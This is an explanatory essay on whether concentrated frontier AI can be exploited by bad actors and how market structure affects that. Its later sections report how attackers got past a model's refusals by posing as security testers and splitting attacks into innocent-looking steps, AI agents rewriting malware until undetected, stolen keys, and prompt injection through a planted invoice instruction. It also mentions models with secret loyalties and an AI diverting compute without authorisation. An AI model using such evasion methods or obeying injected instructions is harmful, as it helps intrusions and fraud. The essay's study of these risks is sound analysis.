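# Can large, centralised AI systems be exploited by bad actors, and do markets make it worse?

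## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, keep them on computers that they own or rent, and sell access to others. Critics argue that this arrangement puts a dangerous tool within reach of criminals, employees, chief executives and governments, and that commercial competition makes the danger worse. A person can accept some parts of this argument and reject others.

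The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write prose, produce computer code and operate a computer, whereas older AI software did a single job. The company that trains a frontier model, and usually also runs it, is its developer; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In training, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, images and other data. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its internal connections. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (computing capacity, mostly specialised chips) can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the resources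 to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most developers of frontier models do not release the weights. Customers send requests through a website, or from their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The model runs in a data centre, and only its answer is sent back. Every use therefore goes through the developer, which can filter out harmful requests, close accounts, change the model for all its customers at once, or keep its best model for itself. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, gives up nearly all of this control because nobody can recall the copies.

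Centralising an AI system gives its operator a single place to stop fraudsters, but it also gives thieves, governments and insiders (people with authorised access, from engineers up to the chief executive) a single place to seize.

### The five premises

*Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar wrote in 2025 for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is one of the fullest statements of the worry. She argues that large undertakings have always needed many people, and so some degree of consent. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI systems can do the work, a small group no longer has to persuade anyone, and the groups with the best systems gain the most. Institutions designed for a world of human labour may then fail to restrain those groups, and the people who end up in charge may be malevolent or just very selfish.

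Hadshar's concern is with the extreme case. The wider argument also takes in ordinary crime and the part that markets play, and it rests on five premises:

1. **Frontier models give great power to whoever directs them.** The tests are what outsiders have already managed to do with these models, and whether control of AI could let a small group take over a country.
2. **Few people control them.** How firm this is depends on why the most capable systems are in so few hands.
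3. **Someone with harmful or selfish aims can gain use or control of them.** Outsiders, the people who run a system, and governments each have their own way in, so each needs a separate look.
4. **Existing checks would not stop that person.** Here one has to ask what restrains the companies now, and whether spreading AI more widely would add a check or remove one.
5. **Markets reward the harmful use, or fail to punish it.** This turns on whether competition makes developers take more risks and whether the pursuit of profit leads to harmful products.

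The whole argument needs all five premises, but parts of it need fewer. A swindler who uses a chatbot to write convincing letters does damage however many companies offer chatbots, and a dictator who commandeers a model does not need a market. The premise about few controllers adds scale, because a single theft, order or change in a controller's intentions could redirect a system on which millions of people rely.

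Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a catastrophe scenario does not support the whole chain, and the same applies to this argument. If each of the five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The premises are probably not independent, since a more powerful system is also harder to check, and that raises the figure. There is also more than one route to harm, so a low probability for one is limited reassurance about the others.

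### Market share and power

"Concentration" can refer to markets or to power. Market concentration means that a few firms hold a large share of sales or of a key input. For example, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 per cent of companies' use of language models through APIs. Power concentration means that a few people can get the outcomes they want even when others resist.

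The second definition goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, build on this by defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including against opposition. They call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. AI must have enabled one actor or a small group to acquire the power, its holders must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An AI company would not meet these conditions through great wealth alone.

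Suppose that one company supplies nine in ten of the language models that hospitals buy. It can charge more than it could against strong rivals, and it may let quality slide, but it cannot decide which patients a hospital treats. Doctors and managers decide that, within the law. Now suppose that the hospitals have dismissed the staff who could work without the model, and that no rival could take over within a year. The supplier might now win concessions unrelated to price, such as a say in the rules on patient data, by threatening to withdraw the service. Its market share is the same in both cases, but in the second the hospitals can no longer refuse its demands.

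Critics of large technology firms focus on how the first condition leads to the second. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which covers human rights in the European Union, describes the problem as "not merely a competition issue", because control of compute, data, models and distribution creates dependencies that workers, smaller firms and even governments find hard to escape. It proposes contestability as the remedy, meaning that people must in practice be able to understand a decision, negotiate terms, change provider or obtain a review. Having a second product on the market does not guarantee any of these.

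Power can also concentrate without a concentrated market. A head of state who commands the police and the army could buy surveillance tools from ten competing vendors and benefit from their competition. So breaking up a dominant supplier may lower prices substantially but do little to prevent tyranny.

### Whose aims, and who pays

The phrase "bad actors" covers people with different motives. A malicious actor intends harm or means to profit directly from it, like an extortionist who has a model write malicious software. A self-interested actor wants money or power and accepts harm to others as a side effect, like an executive who releases a poorly tested product because a rival is about to release one. Fines and liability can deter a self-interested company, but a determined attacker has to be caught or locked out. The distinction also affects the argument, because the premise about harmful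 or selfish aims is much easier to satisfy if ordinary selfishness counts.

Both sorts of actor engage in misuse, which is a person's use of an AI system to cause harm. The other major worry about AI is misalignment, in which a system might come to pursue its own aims against its makers' wishes. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. Engineering a model to do what its operator wants therefore does not prevent misuse, and may even make the model more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

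Misuse overlaps with other kinds of AI risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) separated deliberate human use of AI as a weapon from dangerous capabilities that could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledged that an AI that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. A model with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition that someone has trained into it to serve a particular person or group, is also hard to classify because it does what an insider intended while working against everyone else who uses it.

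The premise about markets relies on the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is left out of its price. The textbook example is a factory that dumps waste in a river. The factory and its customers agree on a price, and the fishermen downstream, who had no part in the deal, lose their catch. Similarly, a developer may sell a month's access to an AI system to a customer who uses it to cheat a pensioner out of her savings. The developer and the customer both gain at her expense. Unless a court, a regulator or an insurer makes the developer pay for such losses, the developer has too little financial reason to spend money on preventing further fraud.

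Economists have begun to model this formally for AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that diverts part of a firm's computing capacity to an unauthorised task. If the diversion also hurts other firms, investors in AI may not bear all the costs, which raises the question of whether a government could make society better off by curbing investment. The wrongdoer in the model is the AI itself, but the gap between private and social cost would be the same if the wrongdoer were human.

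Saeri and colleagues offer some evidence that the gap is real, or at least that experts see one. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. People who are able to prevent a harm tend to do too little about it when they won't suffer it themselves.

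Governments help shape the AI market, so it is not purely free. They buy AI systems, restrict exports of advanced chips and subsidise the factories that make them, and the European Union applies competition, data-protection and AI law to the companies. A government can also be an overbearing customer. Stead and Hobbs call a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" for the risks they describe. So when a developer does something harmful, it may be acting for profit or to satisfy a government, and it will often be hard to tell which.

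### Who presses the argument, and who doubts it

AI safety researchers and critics of large technology firms have made versions of this argument for years, and some of the people who run these firms now make it too. On 23 August 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a few companies or people would end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. Altman also argued that fear of AI escaping human control could itself concentrate control in this way, because frightened people conclude that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

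Wheatley took the remark as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants governments to regulate AI more strictly and has warned of what his company's Mythos model could do in the wrong hands. Altman clearly has a stake in the matter, because OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed and is one of the few companies he was warning about. His warning against concentrated control is also a convenient reply to a rival who favours regulation, though neither interest makes him wrong. According to Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, three weeks later he listed two ways AI could go very badly and spoke of a "narrow middle path" between them: loss of human control, and the concentration of enormous power in one person, company or country.

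Many specialists share at least part of the concern. A panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues ranked power centralisation and competition between developers among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. It gave competition a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophic results within five years if nobody took extra precautions. With practical precautions, its estimate for competition no longer exceeded 10 per cent, but its estimate for power centralisation still did. These estimates are opinions, and "catastrophic" covered anything from 100 billion dollars of damage to a million deaths, so they are weak evidence of how likely the worst cases are.

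Doubters mostly attack the premises that a few actors will control AI and that checks on them will fail. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for any single actor to keep a decisive lead. He also says countermeasures have always followed new technologies, and expects personal AI assistants to screen out manipulation much as spam filters screen e-mail. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar also acknowledges the objections that AI may never become powerful enough, that people who hold power today (including voters and the press) may defend it successfully, and that would-be usurpers may hold back for fear that the AI would turn on them.

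Another objection accepts that power may concentrate but points to the benefits. A sole developer would face no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, and fewer people could use AI to build biological weapons. Hadshar ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but concedes that its net effect on the other risks from AI is unclear.

LeCun's reasons, as given here, come from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of why commentators disagree about AI risk. The researchers used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind each, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. Then they paired optimists with pessimists and looked for where each pair's reasoning first became incompatible.

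On existential risk, optimists and pessimists mostly share the same values and agree about current facts, but differ over what causes what and what will happen next. Causal beliefs made up 40.1 per cent of these root disagreements but only 28.6 per cent of the premises, and forecasts made up 25.7 per cent of the disagreements but only 10.7 per cent of the premises. Current facts made up 19.0 per cent of the disagreements, compared with 38.6 per cent of the premises, and values accounted for only 11.1 per cent of the disagreements.

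The sample consists of guests on one show, and the pessimists among them worry mainly about AI escaping control, so the percentages apply to human misuse only by analogy. Koçak and colleagues come closer to the subject in one pairing, which contrasts the views of Altman, as the optimist, and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs. Both accept that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared or concentrated, whether displacement will correct itself without deliberate policy, and how much is owed to people hurt by a change that is good on average.

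## Why are the most capable systems in so few hands?

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but using it to answer one more request is cheap. Industries with costs like these tend to end up with few firms, even if none of them behaves badly. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains how this applies to AI and describes other factors that favour big developers: data, scarce staff, ownership ties between suppliers and customers, and the use of AI to do AI research. It also found that developers were competing fiercely. Two years later, the industry still shows both the pressure towards concentration and the fierce competition, so some people expect a monopoly and others expect a commodity business.

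### Fixed costs

A developer has three kinds of cost. Pre-training, the first stage of training, is a fixed cost, the same whether ten people use the model or a billion. Adapting the model to a particular job, such as reading medical records, adds a smaller fixed cost for each job. Running the model for customers, known as inference, adds a cost for every request.

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion training a model, and each unit of service it sells costs another $1 in chips and electricity. If it sells one billion units, each unit's share of the training cost is $2, so the average cost is $3. If it sells four billion, that share falls to 50 cents and the average cost to $1.50. At a market price of $2, a firm selling four billion units makes a $2 billion profit, while a firm selling one billion loses $1 billion, even if their models are identical.

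The same numbers can be used to work out how many developers a market can support. At a price of $2, every unit sold leaves $1 towards the cost of training. If customers buy four billion units, that makes $4 billion, enough for two developers. If the next generation of models costs $6 billion each and sales double to eight billion units, the resulting $8 billion covers only one developer. With quadrupled sales, there would still be room for two. Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs push the industry towards natural monopoly (a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several) while growing demand pushes the other way, and they thought it unclear which would grow faster.

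Costs have grown. One estimate puts the cost of the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million. OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. That sum covers all of OpenAI's computing, not just one model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the money Anthropic has raised at $141 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

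The textbook picture fits AI less well than it fits word processors, which cost almost nothing to run for another customer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and half to serving customers. The compute needed to serve customers grows with sales, so a large firm has no automatic advantage there over a smaller rival that pays the same price for chips. Smaller firms struggle to match the spending on research and training, which a developer has to repeat for every generation of models.

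### Data, staff and ownership ties

Data is the most disputed of the other forces. Companies that own large platforms can train on data from them. Google uses material from YouTube, Meta uses material from Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk's xAI uses posts from X. Developers without such platforms find more of the web closed to them. Korinek and Vipra cite a count in which 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages for training. Developers can also train on what users ask a popular product, and the better model then attracts more users.

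They consider this loop weaker than the ones that entrenched search engines and social networks, because user data is not the main source of better models and a ChatGPT user gains little when a neighbour joins. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that such a loop can favour the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough as a firm collects more. For example, a model that has seen a million tax questions learns little from another thousand, but a rival that has seen only ten thousand may learn a good deal from them.

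A data advantage may not last. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that a key factor is whether firms can trade data with one another. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, which the Mercatus Center published in 2025, argues that developers can already get enough data, either free or by paying for it. The number of firms that have entered the market somewhat supports this. But developers also increasingly train on synthetic data, which AI models generate for the purpose. Generating it takes chips, so developers without enough chips are less able to make up for a lack of data.

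Habit probably protects the leading AI companies more than data does. Korinek and Vipra think user inertia makes it far harder for a competitor to win customers, even with an equally good product.

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and it takes years to learn. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips and good colleagues, so a newcomer usually has to pay a premium to hire them away from the market leaders. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry also rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022, which leaves fewer people to teach the next cohort. When Meta wanted to catch up in 2025, it offered top researchers enormous pay packages. For Meta, the barrier was again mostly money, because a company that can afford such offers can overcome a shortage of talent.

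Another reason is vertical integration, in which one company owns successive stages of production. Google designs its own AI chips, owns the data centres that house them, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine and e-mail service. This can be good for customers, since a single owner does not add a separate profit margin at every stage. But it can also let the owner deny rivals chips or access to customers.

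In 2024, Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could "strangle OpenAI" because it was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud supplier while also developing competing models. OpenAI has since signed cloud deals with Google and Amazon, making it less dependent on Microsoft. But AI developers still rely on competitors for compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Amazon and Google, which both have their own AI divisions, as Anthropic's main suppliers of compute.

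### AI that speeds up AI research

AI developers can also use their models to help build better ones, an advantage with no counterpart among older digital platforms. Models now do a good deal of programming, which is a large part of AI research, so a developer with a better internal model than its competitors can build the next one sooner. That widens its lead and makes the following step quicker still. According to Korinek and Vipra, the leader pulls away only as long as further progress does not become harder too fast. If that condition holds for long enough, the leader becomes a monopoly that no newcomer can challenge by raising money.

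In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are currently within a few months of each other. But if AI greatly accelerates research, Cotra argues, those few months would become a much larger gap in capability, so the leader could gain enormously without lengthening its lead in time.

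If capability doubles every *D* months, a developer with a lead of *L* months has a system 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its rival's. The same lead in time therefore gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If capability doubles once a year, a three-month lead makes the leader's system 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable, which customers might hardly notice. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 2³, or 8, times as capable.

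Capability has no agreed unit, so the factor of eight may be easier to understand as eight times as much research done in a day. Monthly doubling is an assumption about a future in which AI does most of the research. Cotra thinks there is "a good chance" that a developer a few months ahead at that point would soon have vastly more powerful AI than anyone else, though she says the details depend heavily on how fast progress becomes.

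An important way for followers to keep up would be to use the leader's AI for their own research, but they can do this only if the leader sells its best model. Cotra would therefore require AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, and Korinek and Vipra likewise suggest giving outsiders quick access to the most capable tools. A closer race might reduce safety.

### How strong is the competition?

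In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 17 points on the leaderboard's chess-style ratings, which means it had a 52 per cent chance of users preferring its answer. Against the fifth-placed model, Meta's, it had a 57 per cent chance. xAI took third place within 17 months of its founding.

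Korinek and Vipra also noted that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. In the extreme case, which economists call Bertrand competition, firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of one more unit. In the invented example above, that price is $1, at which nobody recovers the $2 billion. Such prices cannot last unless investors keep paying, so fierce competition may be only a stage on the way to concentration. In several internet markets, firms lost money for years until only one or a few survived, and the survivors then earned monopoly profits. An early sign of similar consolidation in AI came in March 2024, when Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

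Developers had not left the market in large numbers by the spring of 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, tracks which models offer the best performance at each price. According to its *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers with such a model rose from two to eight in about three years, and a model typically keeps that position for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent.

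Customers save less than the fall in prices suggests. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. So a task may cost more even as the price per token falls.

The leading developers' models were also close in capability. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, OpenAI's best publicly available model scored 159 in May 2026, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 152.

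Anyone with enough chips can offer open-weight models to customers, which limits what the leading companies can charge for anything but their newest work. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, when it was about three months. The increase might be an early effect of AI speeding up research inside the leading companies, but a change of one month is too small to tell.

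How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months.

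Catching up with a leading model also seems to be much cheaper than building one first. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, two points below OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth of the compute to train it, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. This considerably weakens the argument from fixed costs. In the invented example, a follower that spends $200 million on its model instead of $2 billion breaks even at 200 million units, a tenth of what the leader needs at the same price. It would probably have to charge less because its model would be less advanced, but it could survive.

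*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) draws the strong conclusion that AI will resemble the electricity grid, with several providers, near-commodity prices, and users rather than suppliers capturing most of the value. In many countries, though, power stations compete with each other while a single company owns the wires, and AI may resemble the grid in this respect too.

This evidence covers only models that the public can use, so a developer that keeps its best system for its own researchers may be further ahead than any leaderboard shows. And a four-month lag is reassuring only while four months of progress is modest, an assumption that Cotra's argument calls into question.

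### Monopoly, oligopoly or neither?

The answer depends on the part of the industry. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in each layer with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

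| Layer | Largest suppliers | Index | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | Monopoly |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Near-monopoly |
| AI chips | One firm, about 86% | At least 7,400 | One dominant firm |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms, 100% | 4,174 | Oligopoly |
| Cloud computing of all kinds | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 | Oligopoly |
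| Models, by use on one platform | Largest firm, 19% | About 1,150 | Oligopoly at the frontier, neither behind it |

Akimitsu gives only Nvidia's share of the AI chip market, 86%, but that share alone puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared market shares, at about 7,400 or more. Nvidia's most serious competitors include its own customers. At the end of 2025 Google held more AI compute than any other company, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs for itself. Amazon also designs AI chips, and Anthropic rents large numbers of them.

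The monopolies at the top of the table have a limited kind of power. ASML, a Dutch company, could delay the whole industry by withholding its machines, but it cannot read a customer's requests or change how a model behaves. The data centre and model layers matter most for misuse.

The figure of 1,410 for data centres understates how concentrated the market is, because it covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI. Hyperscalers are the largest owners of data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most members of this oligopoly continue to spend heavily, and hyperscalers' capital expenditure came to $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

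However, owning chips is different from using them. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak computing power.

| Developer | Median estimate (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
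| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's best guess for all the AI chips running at the time is 16 million, which would give the five developers 38 per cent. If new chips take six months to install rather than three, the total falls to about 12 million and their share rises to half. The other chips are used to recommend videos and advertisements, run open-weight models, and serve smaller developers and scientists, among other things. So there is plenty of computing power outside the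 frontier developers, though much of it belongs to the same five hyperscalers.

The leading AI companies' share of the world's compute may grow quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, faster than the world total. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute. Their compute then quadruples every year while the world total triples, so their share reaches about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Epoch AI doubts that growth can continue at this rate without an economic transformation, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

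Even so, some consolidation is visible. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data centre capacity from xAI, a competitor with hundreds of thousands of chips. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's two big data centres in Memphis, and part of the second. Chips are also getting scarcer relative to demand. Rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, and Epoch AI's researchers estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold. In a shortage, a small developer may be unable to rent the chips it needs at a price it can afford.

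At the model layer, the index of about 1,150 is the least reliable number in the first table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many different models, and Akimitsu warns that it is a snapshot of one platform. People who use such a service are presumably more willing than most to switch models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of the activity there. An earlier estimate, however, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 88 per cent of business API use. Even if those three had equal shares, the index would be about 2,600, well above the American threshold.

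The market for the newest and most capable models is an oligopoly, in which a handful of developers can afford to compete and the lead changes often. The market for models about half a year older is not, because dozens of developers offer them and anyone can download several of the best. Few people therefore control frontier models, but so far any given level of capability has stayed in so few hands for only months.

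The concentration is much greater when measured by country. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models that Akimitsu counts as frontier models in 2025, and American organisations released 68. Two governments therefore have jurisdiction over the makers of about 90 per cent of these models.

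## How can outsiders exploit a system they do not control?

An outsider has no authority over a frontier model and normally never sees its weights, but can still exploit it in four ways. They can open an account and use the model for harm, buy or steal access meant for somebody else, hijack an AI agent that another organisation runs, or copy the model. The developer can close a misused account as soon as it finds one, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

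### Ordinary access

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, to break into computer networks. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step.

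Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got round this by posing as employees of security firms who were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked innocent one at a time. Such attacks are hard to detect with a filter that examines single requests, because attackers and legitimate security testers ask many of the same questions. The sustained pattern of activity eventually exposed the group. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims and the authorities.

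Claude gave the group cheap labour more than new hacking tools. The group relied overwhelmingly on openly available tools, which Claude operated faster than any human team could. But Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results.

Less than a year later, many kinds of attacker were working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking group, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Another operation targeted about 50 organisations, and two of the people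 behind it were undergraduates at a Chinese university. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an attack from its sophistication.

Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions that a developer sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more skilled attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid being watched. The figure is therefore a poor measure of total misuse. It also doesn't show how many people were stopped for good, since a banned user can often open a new account with a different e-mail address and payment card.

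Better filters help, but they don't stop every attack. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Before the 2026 launch of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Even so, Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible at present.

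Some harmful uses give a filter almost nothing to detect. One operator ran a network of dating apps that showed users about three AI personas for every real person and charged them to keep talking. Claude wrote the personas' messages, about 2.36 million in two weeks. The operator's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts, most of which belonged to networks of Chinese resellers.

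### Access meant for others

A company that builds a product on a frontier model identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password and lets the model's developer bill the right customer. Programmers sometimes leave keys in public code or inside a mobile app, where criminals look for them. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell the stolen key, use computing at the victim's expense, and hide behind the victim's name, since the activity appears under it.

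Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, relying entirely on stolen keys. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions.

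Brokers also pass stolen keys to unofficial resellers, who use each one until it runs out. Not all of the resellers' customers are criminals. Some only want a discount or live in a country the developer does not serve, and they can become victims themselves. One group sold cheap "Claude" access that led to a different model, while its software stole the customers' real Anthropic credentials for sale to other resellers. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) adds that underground markets now sell jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services.

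The trade seems to have contributed to a recent rise in attacks. In late September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the attackers' low costs to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

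That finding combines open models and resold access, so it does not show how much of the rise depended on centralised systems. The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, that their software was noisy and easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The danger is mostly to organisations whose poor security had gone unexploited because nobody had the time to look for it.

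A developer may also withhold a model from the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave access only to selected partners, such as Apple and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group on the chat service Discord gained access to the model the same day.

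The group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, and an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped. Members gave Bloomberg, which broke the story, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, and said it had no evidence that the problem went further. The group said it was merely curious. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks but still had access more than two weeks after the announcement.

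This is the best-documented case of unauthorised access to a restricted model in 2026. It did no known damage, but it shows that a restricted model is only as secure as the least secure organisation with access to it. Cutting off stolen access is technically simple, but the developer first has to identify which user is the thief.

### Hijacked agents

An AI agent reads e-mails, web pages and documents and acts on them with the permissions its operator has granted. An attacker can exploit this without a password or an account with the developer, by planting instructions in something the agent will read. This technique is called prompt injection. For example, if an agent pays a company's invoices, a fraudster could send an invoice containing an instruction to make all future payments to a new account. The underlying model receives the operator's instructions and the invoice as one stream of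 text, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will follow only the operator's instructions.

Someone who hijacks an agent gets the agent's permissions but not the model itself, so the damage depends on what the operator lets the agent access. An agent that can only summarise documents may produce a false summary, while one that holds passwords can leak them.

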